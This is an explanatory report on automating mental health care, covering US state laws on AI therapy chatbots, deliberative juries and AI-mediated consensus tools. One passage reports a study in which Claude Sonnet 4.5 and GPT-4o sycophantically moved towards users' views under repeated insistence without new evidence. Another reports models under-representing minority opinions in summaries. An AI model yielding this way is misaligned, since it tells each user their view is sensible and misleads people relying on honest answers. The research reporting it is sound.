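Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the classic argument of this kind. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning users' statements into questions. In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues proposed that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not replace people in work that depends on respect, understanding and love, even if they could do it. Because his objection does not depend on the software performing badly, better software does not answer it.

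One objection to automation is that when a health service answers someone's despair with a machine, it treats her as not worth an hour of anybody's time. A representative of California's family therapists, quoted by the Office of Senator Padilla, made part of this argument, saying that clients in therapy place their trust in the human they are talking to.

Many users would disagree. A man who has never told anyone about being abused may choose a chatbot because no person will be listening, and he may feel relieved rather than slighted. Overruling him to protect his dignity is itself disrespectful. A chatbot he uses at 3 a.m. also doesn't replace time with a person if nobody was going to offer him any.

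Defenders of Weizenbaum can say that people get used to poor treatment. Someone who has only ever been on a waiting list may be grateful for a chatbot, but her gratitude does not show that the arrangement is fair. If a health system gives therapists to people with good insurance and chatbots to everyone else, it treats the second group as less important, however satisfied they are. This is hard to deny, but it is an objection to unequal provision rather than to automation itself. A ban would take the chatbots away from the second group while the well-insured kept their therapists.

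Respect rules out some uses of automation. A service should not let a patient believe that a person is writing to her when software is, and it should not assign her to a chatbot without asking whether she would prefer a therapist. Beyond that, reasonable people disagree about what respect in therapy requires, and a legislature that enforces one answer for everyone is choosing an ideal of care for patients who have their own.

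### What eight US states have decided

Legislators in eight US states have passed laws on AI and psychotherapy, and each law favours some parties over others. News reports often call these laws bans, even when they allow some uses of AI. Illinois and Nevada let therapists use AI for paperwork, though Chatlani wrote that both states had "completely banned" it in behavioural health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Only five of these states ban the chatbots, because Colorado and Tennessee restrict what a company may call its chatbot but do not stop it from offering one.

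Nevada has the strictest rule. *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies from making available any AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, with a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation. That wording seems to leave out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, even if people use them for therapy. The law therefore gives people who object to AI therapy for everyone most of what they want. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work, including scheduling, billing and organising session notes, but must check the bills and notes themselves. They don't need a patient's consent for any of this, so the law doesn't help a patient who only wants software kept away from her own notes. It mainly follows the values of the professions, and the state's social workers' association, NASW-NV, says in *AI regulation in Nevada*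 that it led the campaign for the law.

**Illinois** allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public, with or without AI, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025. These professionals may use AI for administration and records, and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. Recording or transcribing a session with AI requires written consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Companies therefore may not offer AI therapy to an adult in Illinois, however well it performs, although she may seek help from a priest or a fellow patient with no clinical training.

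**Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont** also require therapy to come from a qualified professional, according to a comparison of state laws in National Law Review. Maine allows AI to suggest treatment plans if a clinician reviews and approves them. Rhode Island, with limited exceptions, bars therapists from using AI to determine treatment plans, which gives less weight to an individual clinician's judgement. Vermont makes an exception for approved research, according to Digital Health Insights. The National Law Review comparison does not cover these states' consent rules. All three states put professional standards ahead of the choices of willing users.

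A ban without a research exemption can prevent anyone from finding out whether the ban is still necessary. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly proposed adding such an exemption to the state's 2025 act.

**Colorado** left chatbots legal. An early version of its bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026), would have made it unlawful to offer psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it, but the law the governor signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), omits that clause. The final text forbids companies to present AI as a therapist, as equal to one, or as offering the confidentiality a therapist must. A therapist may let AI take part in therapy only if therapist, client and AI are all interacting at the same time, and must approve any treatment plan the AI drafts. These limits do not apply to self-help tools, such as breathing exercises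 and therapeutic homework, that do not diagnose or treat a disorder and make clear that they are no substitute for clinical care. Recording a session requires written consent, and a therapist may not deny therapy to a client who refuses. Colorado's is the only one of the three statutes that protects access to therapy in this way, so it is the most useful to people who refuse automation for themselves.

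Some accounts also misdate the Colorado law. Julie Sullivan, in *Behavioral Health Law Ledger*, gives its effective date as 3 June 2026, which is the day the governor signed it. The law takes effect the day after a 90-day period that follows the end of the legislative session. The Colorado General Assembly's page, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), gives that date as 12 August.

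A separate Colorado law will forbid health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy from 1 January 2027. This directly addresses the fear of displacement, because an insurer that can't pay for a chatbot has less to gain by steering members away from therapists. But it burdens poorer people who would have liked their insurance to cover a chatbot, since they may still use one but will have to pay for it themselves.

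Tennessee prohibits representing AI as a therapist, but it does not ban chatbots as Nevada does or insurance payments as Colorado does. Utah expressly permits mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI. Both laws follow the values of willing users, who can choose for themselves as long as nobody deceives them. Neither law helps keep a therapist available for people who want one.

The table shows how the three statutes with the most detailed rules for therapists would apply to the invented service's tools. It uses the plainest reading of each statute, but regulators could read some clauses differently.

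| Tool | Nevada | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from recorded sessions | Allowed, with no consent rule | Allowed with written consent | Allowed with written consent, and refusing cannot cost the client therapy |
| Triage | Apparently not allowed | Allowed if a professional approves the recommendations and the AI does not detect mental states | Allowed if a professional approves the recommendations |
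| Chatbot between sessions | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed for self-help that does not treat a disorder |

All three either define AI as software that infers from its input what output to produce or leave the definition to another law. A fixed questionnaire that sends everyone above a certain score to the same clinic may fall outside such a definition. But it can take over a clinician's job just as an AI can, so excluding it would do little to satisfy someone who objects to automation in general.

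### California's vetoed bill

California came close to adopting a law of its own. Senate Bill 903, by the Democratic senator Steve Padilla, passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Clinicians were on both sides. The sponsors were associations of psychologists and family therapists, a behavioural health association and the union that organised the Kaiser strike. The opponents included the state's doctors' association, its hospital association and TechNet, which represents technology companies.

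The bill's final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have stopped companies from presenting companion chatbots as therapy. It would have let AI make therapeutic decisions, sort patients or detect their emotions only with a licensed professional's review and approval. The same rule would have applied to AI that talked with patients therapeutically, unless the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the tool for that use. AI would have needed a patient's spoken or written consent to record a session or a triage interview, and patients who refused would have kept their right to care.

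Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he feared that its broad definitions would harm legitimate tools not meant to replace psychotherapy. He objected in particular to requiring a clinician's direct approval for routine screening decisions. TechNet had also objected to this requirement, calling it a "clinician bottleneck" in a state where every county is short of mental health staff.

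The checks would create a bottleneck, but it may be modest. If a clinician in the invented service spent ten minutes checking each of 1,000 triage decisions, the checks would take about 167 hours, a twelfth of the time that the tools could free. The bill also let software give a standard questionnaire, score it and pass the result to a professional, as long as the software did not decide how urgent the case was. Since a mistake about urgency can leave a suicidal person waiting, spending ten minutes on each check seems reasonable. But a check does little good if the clinician feels unable to disagree with the software. On the same day Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected health workers from retaliation for relying on AI or declining to. He thought its standard of proof was impractical and doubted that the labour commissioner had the expertise to judge medical care.

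He did sign AB 1979, which covers health care generally and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. They may not let AI perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. The rule about unlicensed staff is relevant to the strikers' complaint that Kaiser operators sort patients by reading from a script, but it would apply only if AI were giving the directions. AB 1979 is closer to clinical norms than to the position of general objectors, because it keeps a clinician in charge and allows most uses of AI.

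Padilla has said he will reintroduce his bill. California's new legislative session opens on 7 December 2026, so as of 5 December there is no new text.

### When an objection can limit other people

A general objection can justify limits on other people when it identifies a serious harm or injustice, the evidence for it is good, and no milder rule would prevent it. The harm the limit would do to people who lose the tool also has to be counted. Laws against passing software off as a therapist easily meet this standard, because they deprive willing users of nothing they could reasonably want. So do special protections for children. Nevada's ban on therapy chatbots for all adults does not meet the standard on present evidence, though it would be easier to defend with an expiry date and an exception for research.

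Displacing therapists calls for more caution than the evidence alone would suggest, because training new ones takes years. The invented service could adopt the chatbot on the condition that if therapist hours for people who ask for a person fall, it stops enrolling new chatbot users until it restores those hours. This would limit the 700 supporters' access to the chatbot, but it would be fair to them, since many may want a therapist one day.

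Disapproval alone doesn't justify limiting anyone else's care, even when it is sincere, religious or widely shared. The 40 objectors can insist on accurate labels, published staffing figures and a clinician who can step in, because each of these guards against possible harm to them or other patients. If the service meets those conditions and a well-informed adult still prefers the chatbot, the objectors can try to change her mind, but they can't require the service to take it away from her.

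## How consensus is sought and what it leaves out

The invented service could bring some of its patients together to hear evidence and look for a position they can share, rather than going straight to a vote. Health researchers have done this for decades, and AI companies have begun to do it. Organisers often announce a consensus at the end, but they use the word for very different degrees of agreement.

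### Four meanings of consensus

**Unanimity** means that everyone agrees. It gives small minorities the most protection, since any one of the 1,000 patients could stop the service from adopting a tool. But it gives the same power to a person who wants to keep the chatbot from everyone else.

**A supermajority** is a large but not unanimous majority. The organisers set a consensus threshold, the share of participants who must agree for a position to count as the group's. If the threshold is 80%, the 700 supporters fall short because they are only 70% of the patients. But if the 200 indifferent patients abstain and the service counts only the votes cast, the same 700 supporters are 87.5% of the total, which meets the threshold.

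**An overlapping consensus** is agreement on a policy for different reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought people with different religions and philosophies could each find grounds in their own beliefs for the same principles of justice. He was writing about the basic rules of a society, but it also fits smaller questions. A refuser and a supporter of AI might both want staff to ask before software records a session, the refuser because she distrusts the hospital and the supporter because he wants to keep one or two sessions private. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which lasts only as long as neither side is strong enough to win. If the supporters accept the rule merely to keep the refusers quiet, they may drop it once they have the votes.

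**The absence of sustained objection** is the weakest of the four. Bodies that write technical standards use a version of it because their committees would otherwise struggle to finish. A proposal can pass despite members' doubts, as long as nobody important to the decision keeps objecting. This favours people who are able to keep objecting. A patient representative who objects at three meetings but is too ill to attend the fourth will appear from the minutes to have stopped objecting.

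### How juries and Delphi panels work

A citizens' jury is a small group, selected partly by lot, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation, developed the method in the 1970s. A typical jury on health policy goes through these steps:

1. The organisers choose a question and ask experts to prepare evidence on it.
2. They send invitations at random, then select a group from the replies that resembles the population in age, education and so on.
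3. The jurors study the evidence and question the experts.
4. They discuss the question in small groups, which the organisers reshuffle so that everyone hears different views.
5. They draft recommendations in their own words, comment on one another's drafts, revise them and vote.

Members of a Delphi panel usually don't meet. The organisers choose the members, often experts, and send them a list of statements, such as "A patient who asks for a human should not have to use AI triage." Members rate each statement anonymously and may give reasons. The organisers then share a summary of the ratings and reasons, and the members rate the statements again. After two or three rounds, the statements that reach a set level of agreement become the panel's consensus.

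Delphi members answer alone, so nobody can dominate by talking the most. But they also cannot question one another, and someone who sees that she is far from the average may move towards it without having heard a good argument. The result also depends heavily on whom the organisers choose. If 36 clinicians and four patients rate a statement, it can reach 90% agreement even if every patient disagrees. Some panels prevent this by requiring clinicians and patients to reach the agreement threshold separately.

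### What juries have decided about AI in health care

*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes the first national citizens' jury on the subject. In early 2023 the organisers invited 6,000 randomly chosen households and received 109 eligible replies, a response rate of 1.8%. They selected 30 jurors for 15 days of learning and discussion online and three days together in Sydney. Two were too ill to travel, so 28 took part in the final deliberations, where a recommendation needed 24 votes.

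The jury made 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimously. It rejected prohibiting AI and set conditions for its use, such as a national charter managed by an independent board and a rule that an AI system must perform at least as well as current practice. Two jurors had reservations about making access to AI a universal right because they did not want the right to extend beyond citizens and residents. One juror objected to requiring diverse training data, arguing that specialised data might serve people from minority groups better. None of the three objected to AI in health care itself.

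The jury's most useful recommendation for patients who refuse AI is to create guidelines on patients' rights, partly so that patients can decline AI, accept it or learn about the alternatives. The vote was unanimous, so jurors who were keen on AI and those wary of it both supported the recommendation. This may be what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. The recommendation does not specify whether a hospital must provide human care to a patient who declines AI.

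The jury considered when, if ever, Australia should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The experts' evidence and the four case studies were about screening and diagnosis, although many of the recommendations covered health care in general. Someone who is happy for software to read her mammogram may not want to talk to software about her childhood, so the jury's votes are weak evidence of what people think about AI in therapy. The organisers also excluded clinicians, people who work on AI, and people who could not speak English in a group. They did not exclude psychiatric patients, but the letters they sent to households were unlikely to reach anyone living on a locked ward.

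Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same jury in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*. The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and support for AI rose too. All the jurors felt the group respected their opinions, but three thought people did not have equal opportunities to speak, and nearly a third wanted more time. The organisers never told the jurors who had chosen the evidence. Learning may well explain the rise in support, but other experts might not have produced it. Three of the four people who rated the jury's quality had helped to run it.

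A similar team convened a jury on newborn screening in March 2025, but its members did not agree on everything. Aquino, Scarfe and colleagues (2026) report in *Genomic Newborn Screening* that all 30 jurors supported eight recommendations, including separate consent for screening, for keeping data for the child's future care, and for research. Two more recommendations passed by 26 votes. The jurors split 21 to 9 over how much of a baby's genetic data to extract and keep.

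The 21 jurors in the majority wanted to keep all the data because it might save lives through research and help the child later. The other nine wanted to extract only what doctors already understand and can act on. They worried that the data would be misused and that parents would abandon a screening programme that reaches about 99% of newborns. The jury published both positions with their reasons. Aquino's team then concluded that, at least for now, the more limited approach was more likely to preserve public trust. The minority's caution therefore shaped the final advice, even though 70% of the jury had voted the other way. This is defensible because the minority was predicting a harm to everyone, but it would be harder to defend if the nine had merely disliked genetic research.

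In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) brought together two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, for five days each in February 2019. The jurors considered three automated systems: one less accurate than a human expert that fully explained its decisions, one as accurate as the expert that partly explained them, and one more accurate than the expert that explained nothing. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. Only nine chose the most accurate system for recruiting staff, and eight for criminal justice.

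The British jurors had to give up accuracy to get an explanation, unlike the respondents in the 2022 US survey who disliked an unexplained diagnosis, and most decided the explanation was not worth it. The organisers had matched the juries to national opinion on automated decisions, and eight of the 36 jurors had said beforehand that they were "not at all comfortable" with fully automating more of them. But every option was an automated system, so those eight could not vote for a doctor instead.

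People who discuss AI without having to reach a decision also tend to support it with conditions. *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2025) describes eight online groups in June 2022 in which 47 Australians discussed AI in general and a symptom checker. Most supported AI that gave patients and doctors more information, but opposed letting it make decisions about a person's health or replace contact with a doctor. Many people who refuse AI therapy say something similar.

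During the sessions, people who had started out more supportive or more opposed tended to move towards "somewhat support", perhaps because they learned from one another or wanted to fit in. A neutral answer can also reflect strong, conflicting feelings. One participant chose "neither support nor oppose" because they strongly opposed AI for its intrusiveness and strongly supported it for its chance of spotting a tumour. The sample was also unusual, since 89% had a degree and everyone needed a webcam and internet connection to take part.

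### What random selection does to small groups

Suppose 10% of a population refuses automation and organisers draw 30 jurors from it at random. The jury will include three refusers on average. If a recommendation needs 24 votes, seven jurors are needed to block it, so it can still pass if all three refusers vote against it, and the organisers can report a consensus.

A jury may also include nobody from a particular group. If a share *p* of the population holds a view, the chance that none of *n* jurors holds it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the invented service, 4% object to using the tools for anyone, so the chance that a jury of 30 includes none of them is 0.96^30, or about 29%. The table gives this chance for a jury of 30 and minorities of several sizes.

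| Share of the population | Average number on the jury | Chance of none | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.2 | 29% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10% | 3 | 4% | 3% |
| 20% | 6 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 36% | 10.8 | Less than 0.1% | 95% |

The last row uses the share of US adults who told Pew in 2025 that AI should have no role in mental health support. If all of them would vote against an AI therapist after hearing the evidence, a jury would rarely approve one. So a threshold of 24 protects large minorities but does almost nothing for small ones. If 28 jurors attend and the threshold stays at 24, five votes are enough to block approval, and a 10% minority has a 14% chance of having them.

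These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to accept an invitation, but fewer than one household in 50 produced an eligible volunteer for the 2023 jury. People who avoid technology may not want to spend two weeks discussing it online, though committed opponents of AI might be especially keen to take part. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some of the teams the company funded to consult the public found that people recruited online leaned towards optimism about AI.

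Organisers usually stratify, which means reserving places in proportion to the population by age, region and similar traits. This does little to ensure that refusers are included unless refusal is heavily concentrated in one of those groups. Suppose 15% of people over 50 refuse automation and 5% of younger people do, which would be a large difference, and the jury has 15 members from each half of the population. The jury would average three refusers with or without stratification, and stratifying would lower the chance of having none only from 4.2% to 4.0%.

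Checking for agreement within each group has the same weakness. In one of the projects OpenAI funded, every policy from sessions with US participants, even on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The same team found that each session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. They lost to the majority on rules they strongly disagreed with. This minority wanted fewer restrictions on AI, so people who welcome the technology can be outnumbered too.

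### Reserved places, separate forums and minority reports

The most direct remedy is to select jurors by their views, as the British juries did by matching jurors to national opinion. Refusers will then probably be present, but only in proportion to their numbers, so a 10% minority still gets three of 30 seats. It would need seven seats, nearly a quarter of the jury, to guarantee a block. Reserving those seats would give refusers a veto before anyone had heard the evidence, and patients on the waiting list who want a chatbot could reasonably ask for seven seats of their own.

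Frost's evaluation also mentions the objection that people form their views through discussion, so nobody can measure those views in advance as if they were fixed. This is a fair point about opinions on AI, but it doesn't apply to experience. Discussion will not change whether someone has been detained under mental health law or has waited a year for therapy. A jury on AI in mental health care could therefore reserve four or five places for each of these groups without asking what they think of chatbots. These jurors would not control the result, but the other jurors would have to answer them in person.

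Juries on other subjects have done the reverse. The newborn screening jury excluded people with experience of a rare genetic condition, either personally or through a close friend or relative, and instead showed jurors a video of parents telling their stories. This keeps a few passionate jurors from dominating, and it makes sense if the aim is to learn what the general public thinks. But parents who appear only on video cannot object to the wording of the jury's recommendations.

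The organisers of that jury took more care with Indigenous Australians. They sent 630 extra invitations to areas where many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people live, and two of the 30 jurors were Indigenous. They also planned separate yarning circles, a form of group conversation in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander cultures. In a separate forum nobody has to defend an unpopular view in front of a sceptical majority, which could help people who expect psychiatrists not to believe them. But the main jury may never hear the arguments made there, and if the two forums disagree, someone has to decide between them. A service that sets up a separate forum should say beforehand who will decide and how.

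Minority reports require the fewest resources. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends in its guidelines for evaluating juries that the final report include views the majority did not support, and that members be free to add their own report. The newborn screening split shows that this can work, since the nine jurors' published reasons shaped the advice. However, officials can ignore a minority report, as patients involved in psychiatric research have often found. The jury must also include someone who holds the minority view to write the report, and about three juries in ten will have no member from the 4% who object to automation for everyone.

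An opt-out backed by enough therapists could satisfy the 60 patients in the invented service who refuse only for themselves, so they would not need to block anything. One persuasive juror could win the opt-out, so being on the jury matters more to them than having seven votes. The 40 general objectors need to change many more minds.

### Group statements written by AI

Software can now do part of the organisers' work by reading everyone's opinions and drafting a statement for the group. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team published such a system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching mutual understanding through discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each member of a small group writes a paragraph of opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements,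 and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then uses those predictions to run a simulated election among the drafts.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adds that the system drafts 16 statements to produce each winner, and that the members rank four such winners. They then criticise the top-ranked statement, the system revises it, and they vote again. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

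This result is good for minorities who are in the group, but the groups had at most five members. If 10% of people refuse automation, 59% of groups of five will include no refuser. To consult larger populations, Tessler's team suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. If the invented service did this, about 35 of its 100 tables would have no refuser. Most of the others would have one or two, and a view that gets half a sentence at each table could easily disappear when the system merges ten statements into one. Tessler and colleagues warn that aiming for approval in large groups might produce short, bland statements. They also think people should be able to inspect the statements from every stage, which would at least show where a view dropped out.

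General-purpose models have represented minority opinions less well than the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising opinions that 3,000 Americans had written on ten public questions. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings, scored the summaries. They systematically under-represented minority positions and also varied with the order in which the opinions appeared. Developers have since released better models, but a health service should still test whether a model under-represents minority positions before letting it summarise patients' complaints.

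Some critics object to consensus as a goal, rather than to how well AI systems achieve it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should be organised to produce consensus. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI in deliberation but also calls for methods that represent different perspectives without collapsing them into false consensus.

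One way to do that is to produce several statements instead of one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method for producing *k* statements for *n* people, each representing the *n*/*k* people who support it most. With ten statements for the 1,000 patients, each would represent 100 people, so there would be just enough refusers to have their own statement if they could agree on the wording. The 40 general objectors would need a list of 25. Tessler and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, a statement that records what the group agrees on and what it still disagrees about. This is more useful for a decision about automation than a single paragraph everyone can tolerate, because the managers learn which patients they will have to provide for.

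Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that AI should bring disagreement into the open in ordinary conversations too. They want a model to indicate when a view is only one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts between values, and change its position in response to reasons rather than insistence. They tested this with scripted conversations in which a user states a contested view, then repeats it more forcefully without new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. Coders judged these changes of position to be principled in only 18% of cases for Claude and 11% for GPT-4o.

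The test was small and intended as an illustration, and newer models may behave differently. But the problem would matter a great deal in a consultation. Suppose a chatbot interviews all 1,000 patients and agrees with each one. Supporters and refusers will both come away thinking their view is the sensible one, and neither will have heard the other side's best argument.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also ask who decides what counts as a principled reason. If a model changes its answer after a patient describes being restrained on a ward, coders who accept only published research will attribute the change to pressure, while coders who also accept personal experience will count it as principled.

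### Consulting refusers by machine

A patient who refuses automation may also refuse to discuss it with a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) gave 1,850 German adults descriptions of public deliberation tasks, such as moderating a discussion or summarising opinions, and randomly varied whether a person or an AI did each one. Interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower with AI, a small drop given that answers typically varied by about two points. The drop grew with people's worry about AI, reaching an estimated 0.56 points or so for someone whose worry was two points above average. People who saw great benefits in AI showed little or no drop.

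Respondents were especially reluctant about AI that summarises arguments and combines opinions, which is what the Habermas Machine does. They were judging a description, and some might have changed their minds after trying it, since participants in the DeepMind study mostly liked the process. But those participants had agreed to take part. A service that consults patients only through an AI is likely to lose some of the people whose objections it most needs to hear, and the remaining patients will then find it easier to agree.

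Tessler and colleagues recognise that distrust of algorithms could undermine the results, and they suggest explaining the system clearly, showing evidence that it works, and letting people correct its predictions about them. These measures may reassure someone who fears errors, but they give someone who objects to the machine itself no reason to take part. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying takes up so much of participants' time. Under this proposal, an AI would represent even people who believe that AI should not speak for anyone.

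The invented service can avoid this problem by offering meetings run by people, paper forms and telephone calls to anyone who wants them, and by having a person read whatever the refusers send in. With 100 refusers, that is a few days' work. AI could still help with the other 900 replies if those patients don't mind and staff check its summary against a sample of the originals.

### What a declared consensus proves

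A declared consensus shows that the people involved accepted a specific text, under a specific rule, after hearing the evidence they were given. The Australian jurors were recruited through a random mailing, heard expert evidence and were free to recommend no AI at all. All who voted supported guidelines that let patients decline AI. A government that wanted to introduce this right could cite the vote as good evidence that an informed public would accept it.

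However, 28 people can agree unanimously even when many people outside the room disagree. If 10% of the public opposed a recommendation and no discussion would change their minds, 28 people drawn at random would all support it about one time in 20. A service that reports a consensus should therefore publish the number of people who declined to take part, the groups it excluded, the options on the ballot and the number of votes against.

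The jurors in Frost's evaluation generally said they were willing to abide by a group decision they disagreed with, but patients who never took part have not agreed to this. A jury's consensus can give a service a good reason to offer a chatbot, but it cannot replace the consent of a patient who does not want to use one.

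## What to do when positions cannot be reconciled

Positions are irreconcilable when no option is acceptable to all parties, even after information and discussion. In the invented service, 700 patients will still want the tools and 40 will still think nobody should use them, even after a jury has declared a consensus. Managers have a reason to declare an impasse early, because they can then end the discussion and do what they had already planned.

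### Telling a real impasse from an apparent one

*How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* illustrates a real impasse with two imaginary people, Adele and Betty, who want different policies because they disagree about a moral question. They have argued at length and understand each other's position thoroughly, but neither is likely to change her mind soon. They have also looked for new policies, including ones that would give each of them more of what she wants, and found none.

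Many disputes about automation are not yet irreconcilable. The patient who thinks note-taking software can lead to his being detained may not know how the service uses its notes. A service that asks only whether to use a chatbot has not looked for other options.

Victor and Bélisle-Pipon (2024), in *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, reviewed 115 studies of moral values in medical AI. They found 44 conflicts between values, most often between accuracy and transparency, and sorted them into three kinds:

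- **Within a person.** Someone with dementia may want both freedom and safety from a device that guides her through a city, but more of one can mean less of the other.
- **Between people or communities.** Radiologists may want to see how software reached a judgement, while their patients care more that the judgement is correct.
- **Over what a value means.** One person's idea of privacy is that a care robot stays out of the bedroom. Another's is that it saves no recordings.

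The studies also offered three responses. Some added ethical theory, which can justify putting one value first, but only to people who accept the theory. Others gathered evidence about what people value, which cannot show whether they are right to value it. A few tried to avoid the conflict, either by making the technology adjustable or by asking what purpose a value serves for the people who hold it. For example, if patients want transparent software only so that someone is accountable for its mistakes, a hospital can name a responsible person and leave the software as it is.

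The table matches the responses to the conflicts, with examples from mental health care. It largely follows Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, but the advice to let the patient choose comes from Nyrup's *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (2021). Nyrup points out that informed consent can settle a trade-off only when it is between values held by the same patient.

| Conflict | Example | Response that suits it |
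|---|---|---|
| Within a person | A patient wants a chatbot that remembers her and also wants it to keep no record | Ask what she wants each for, then let her choose |
| Between people | One patient wants AI notes and another wants handwritten ones | Adjustable technology, or another way to reach the same end |
| Over a meaning | Staff think "human contact" includes a text message from a nurse, and a patient thinks it means a meeting | Evidence about what each means, then separate settings if possible |

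Adjustable technology works only if some setting is acceptable to both sides. No chatbot setting will satisfy a person who thinks it should be off for everyone. Asking why she thinks so may still help, because if she fears losing therapists, a binding staffing guarantee could address her concern. Any objectors who remain opposed are at a real impasse with the supporters, and the service still has to act.

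### Separate human-only care

The most obvious settlement is to run human-only care alongside automated care. *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* (Raus, Mortier and Eeckloo, 2018) discusses a similar arrangement between hospitals that disagree about euthanasia in places where it is legal. The hospital that opposes euthanasia sends patients who request it to one that does not, and neither has to admit that the other is right. Raus and colleagues call this the pragmatic approach, and it works as long as both sides can accept the practical result.

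In the invented service, separate care takes 200 clinician hours a year. It satisfies the 60 patients who refuse automation in their own care and lets the 700 supporters keep their tools. It cannot satisfy the 40 people who object to automation in anyone's care, because the chatbot still treats other people.

Some of the 40 may even feel that accepting human-only care makes them part of the scheme. As Raus and colleagues note, a hospital that agrees to transfer patients for euthanasia may feel complicit even though no euthanasia takes place there, because people can be responsible for what they approve as well as for what they do. The service can ease this a little by letting people use it without endorsing the arrangement.

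Separate care can also hide a dispute. Raus's team warns that the dominant partner in a network may control which conflicts come up. A manager who writes the refusal form could list the chatbot and the notes but leave out triage, and many patients would never learn that triage was automated.

### A legal exemption

A right in law is more secure, because a new manager cannot withdraw it. The best-known medical example concerns the definition of death. American doctors can normally declare a patient dead when the heart and breathing have stopped for good, or when the whole brain has permanently stopped working, even if a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Many ultra-Orthodox Jews and some Buddhists reject the second test. A 1991 New Jersey law bars doctors from using it if they have reason to believe it would violate the patient's religious beliefs. The patient then counts as alive until the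 heart and breathing stop for good, and insurers may not refuse cover solely because of those beliefs.

A 27-member bioethics commission spent about two years on New Jersey's Declaration of Death Act and a companion law, holding six public hearings and more than twenty open meetings, according to the New Jersey Law Revision Commission's *Final Report Relating to New Jersey Declaration of Death Act* (2013).

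For *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases*, Son and Setta (2018) interviewed 18 hospital chaplains and ethics committee members. Five knew of exemptions at their own hospitals, about 30 to 36 in all over five years, and nobody knew of a request that a hospital had refused. The true number is probably higher, since the hospitals kept no records. The study shows that few families use the exemption, but it did not measure how long patients stayed on ventilators or what other patients went without, so it does not show whether the exemption uses few resources.

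People may also support an exemption they would not use. In *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025) showed 1,386 US adults a short film explaining brain death. Afterwards, 42% agreed that a hospital should have to continue treatment if the family rejects the diagnosis, but only 24% would request this for themselves. If people think about automation in the same way, many patients who like the software could still support a right to human-only care.

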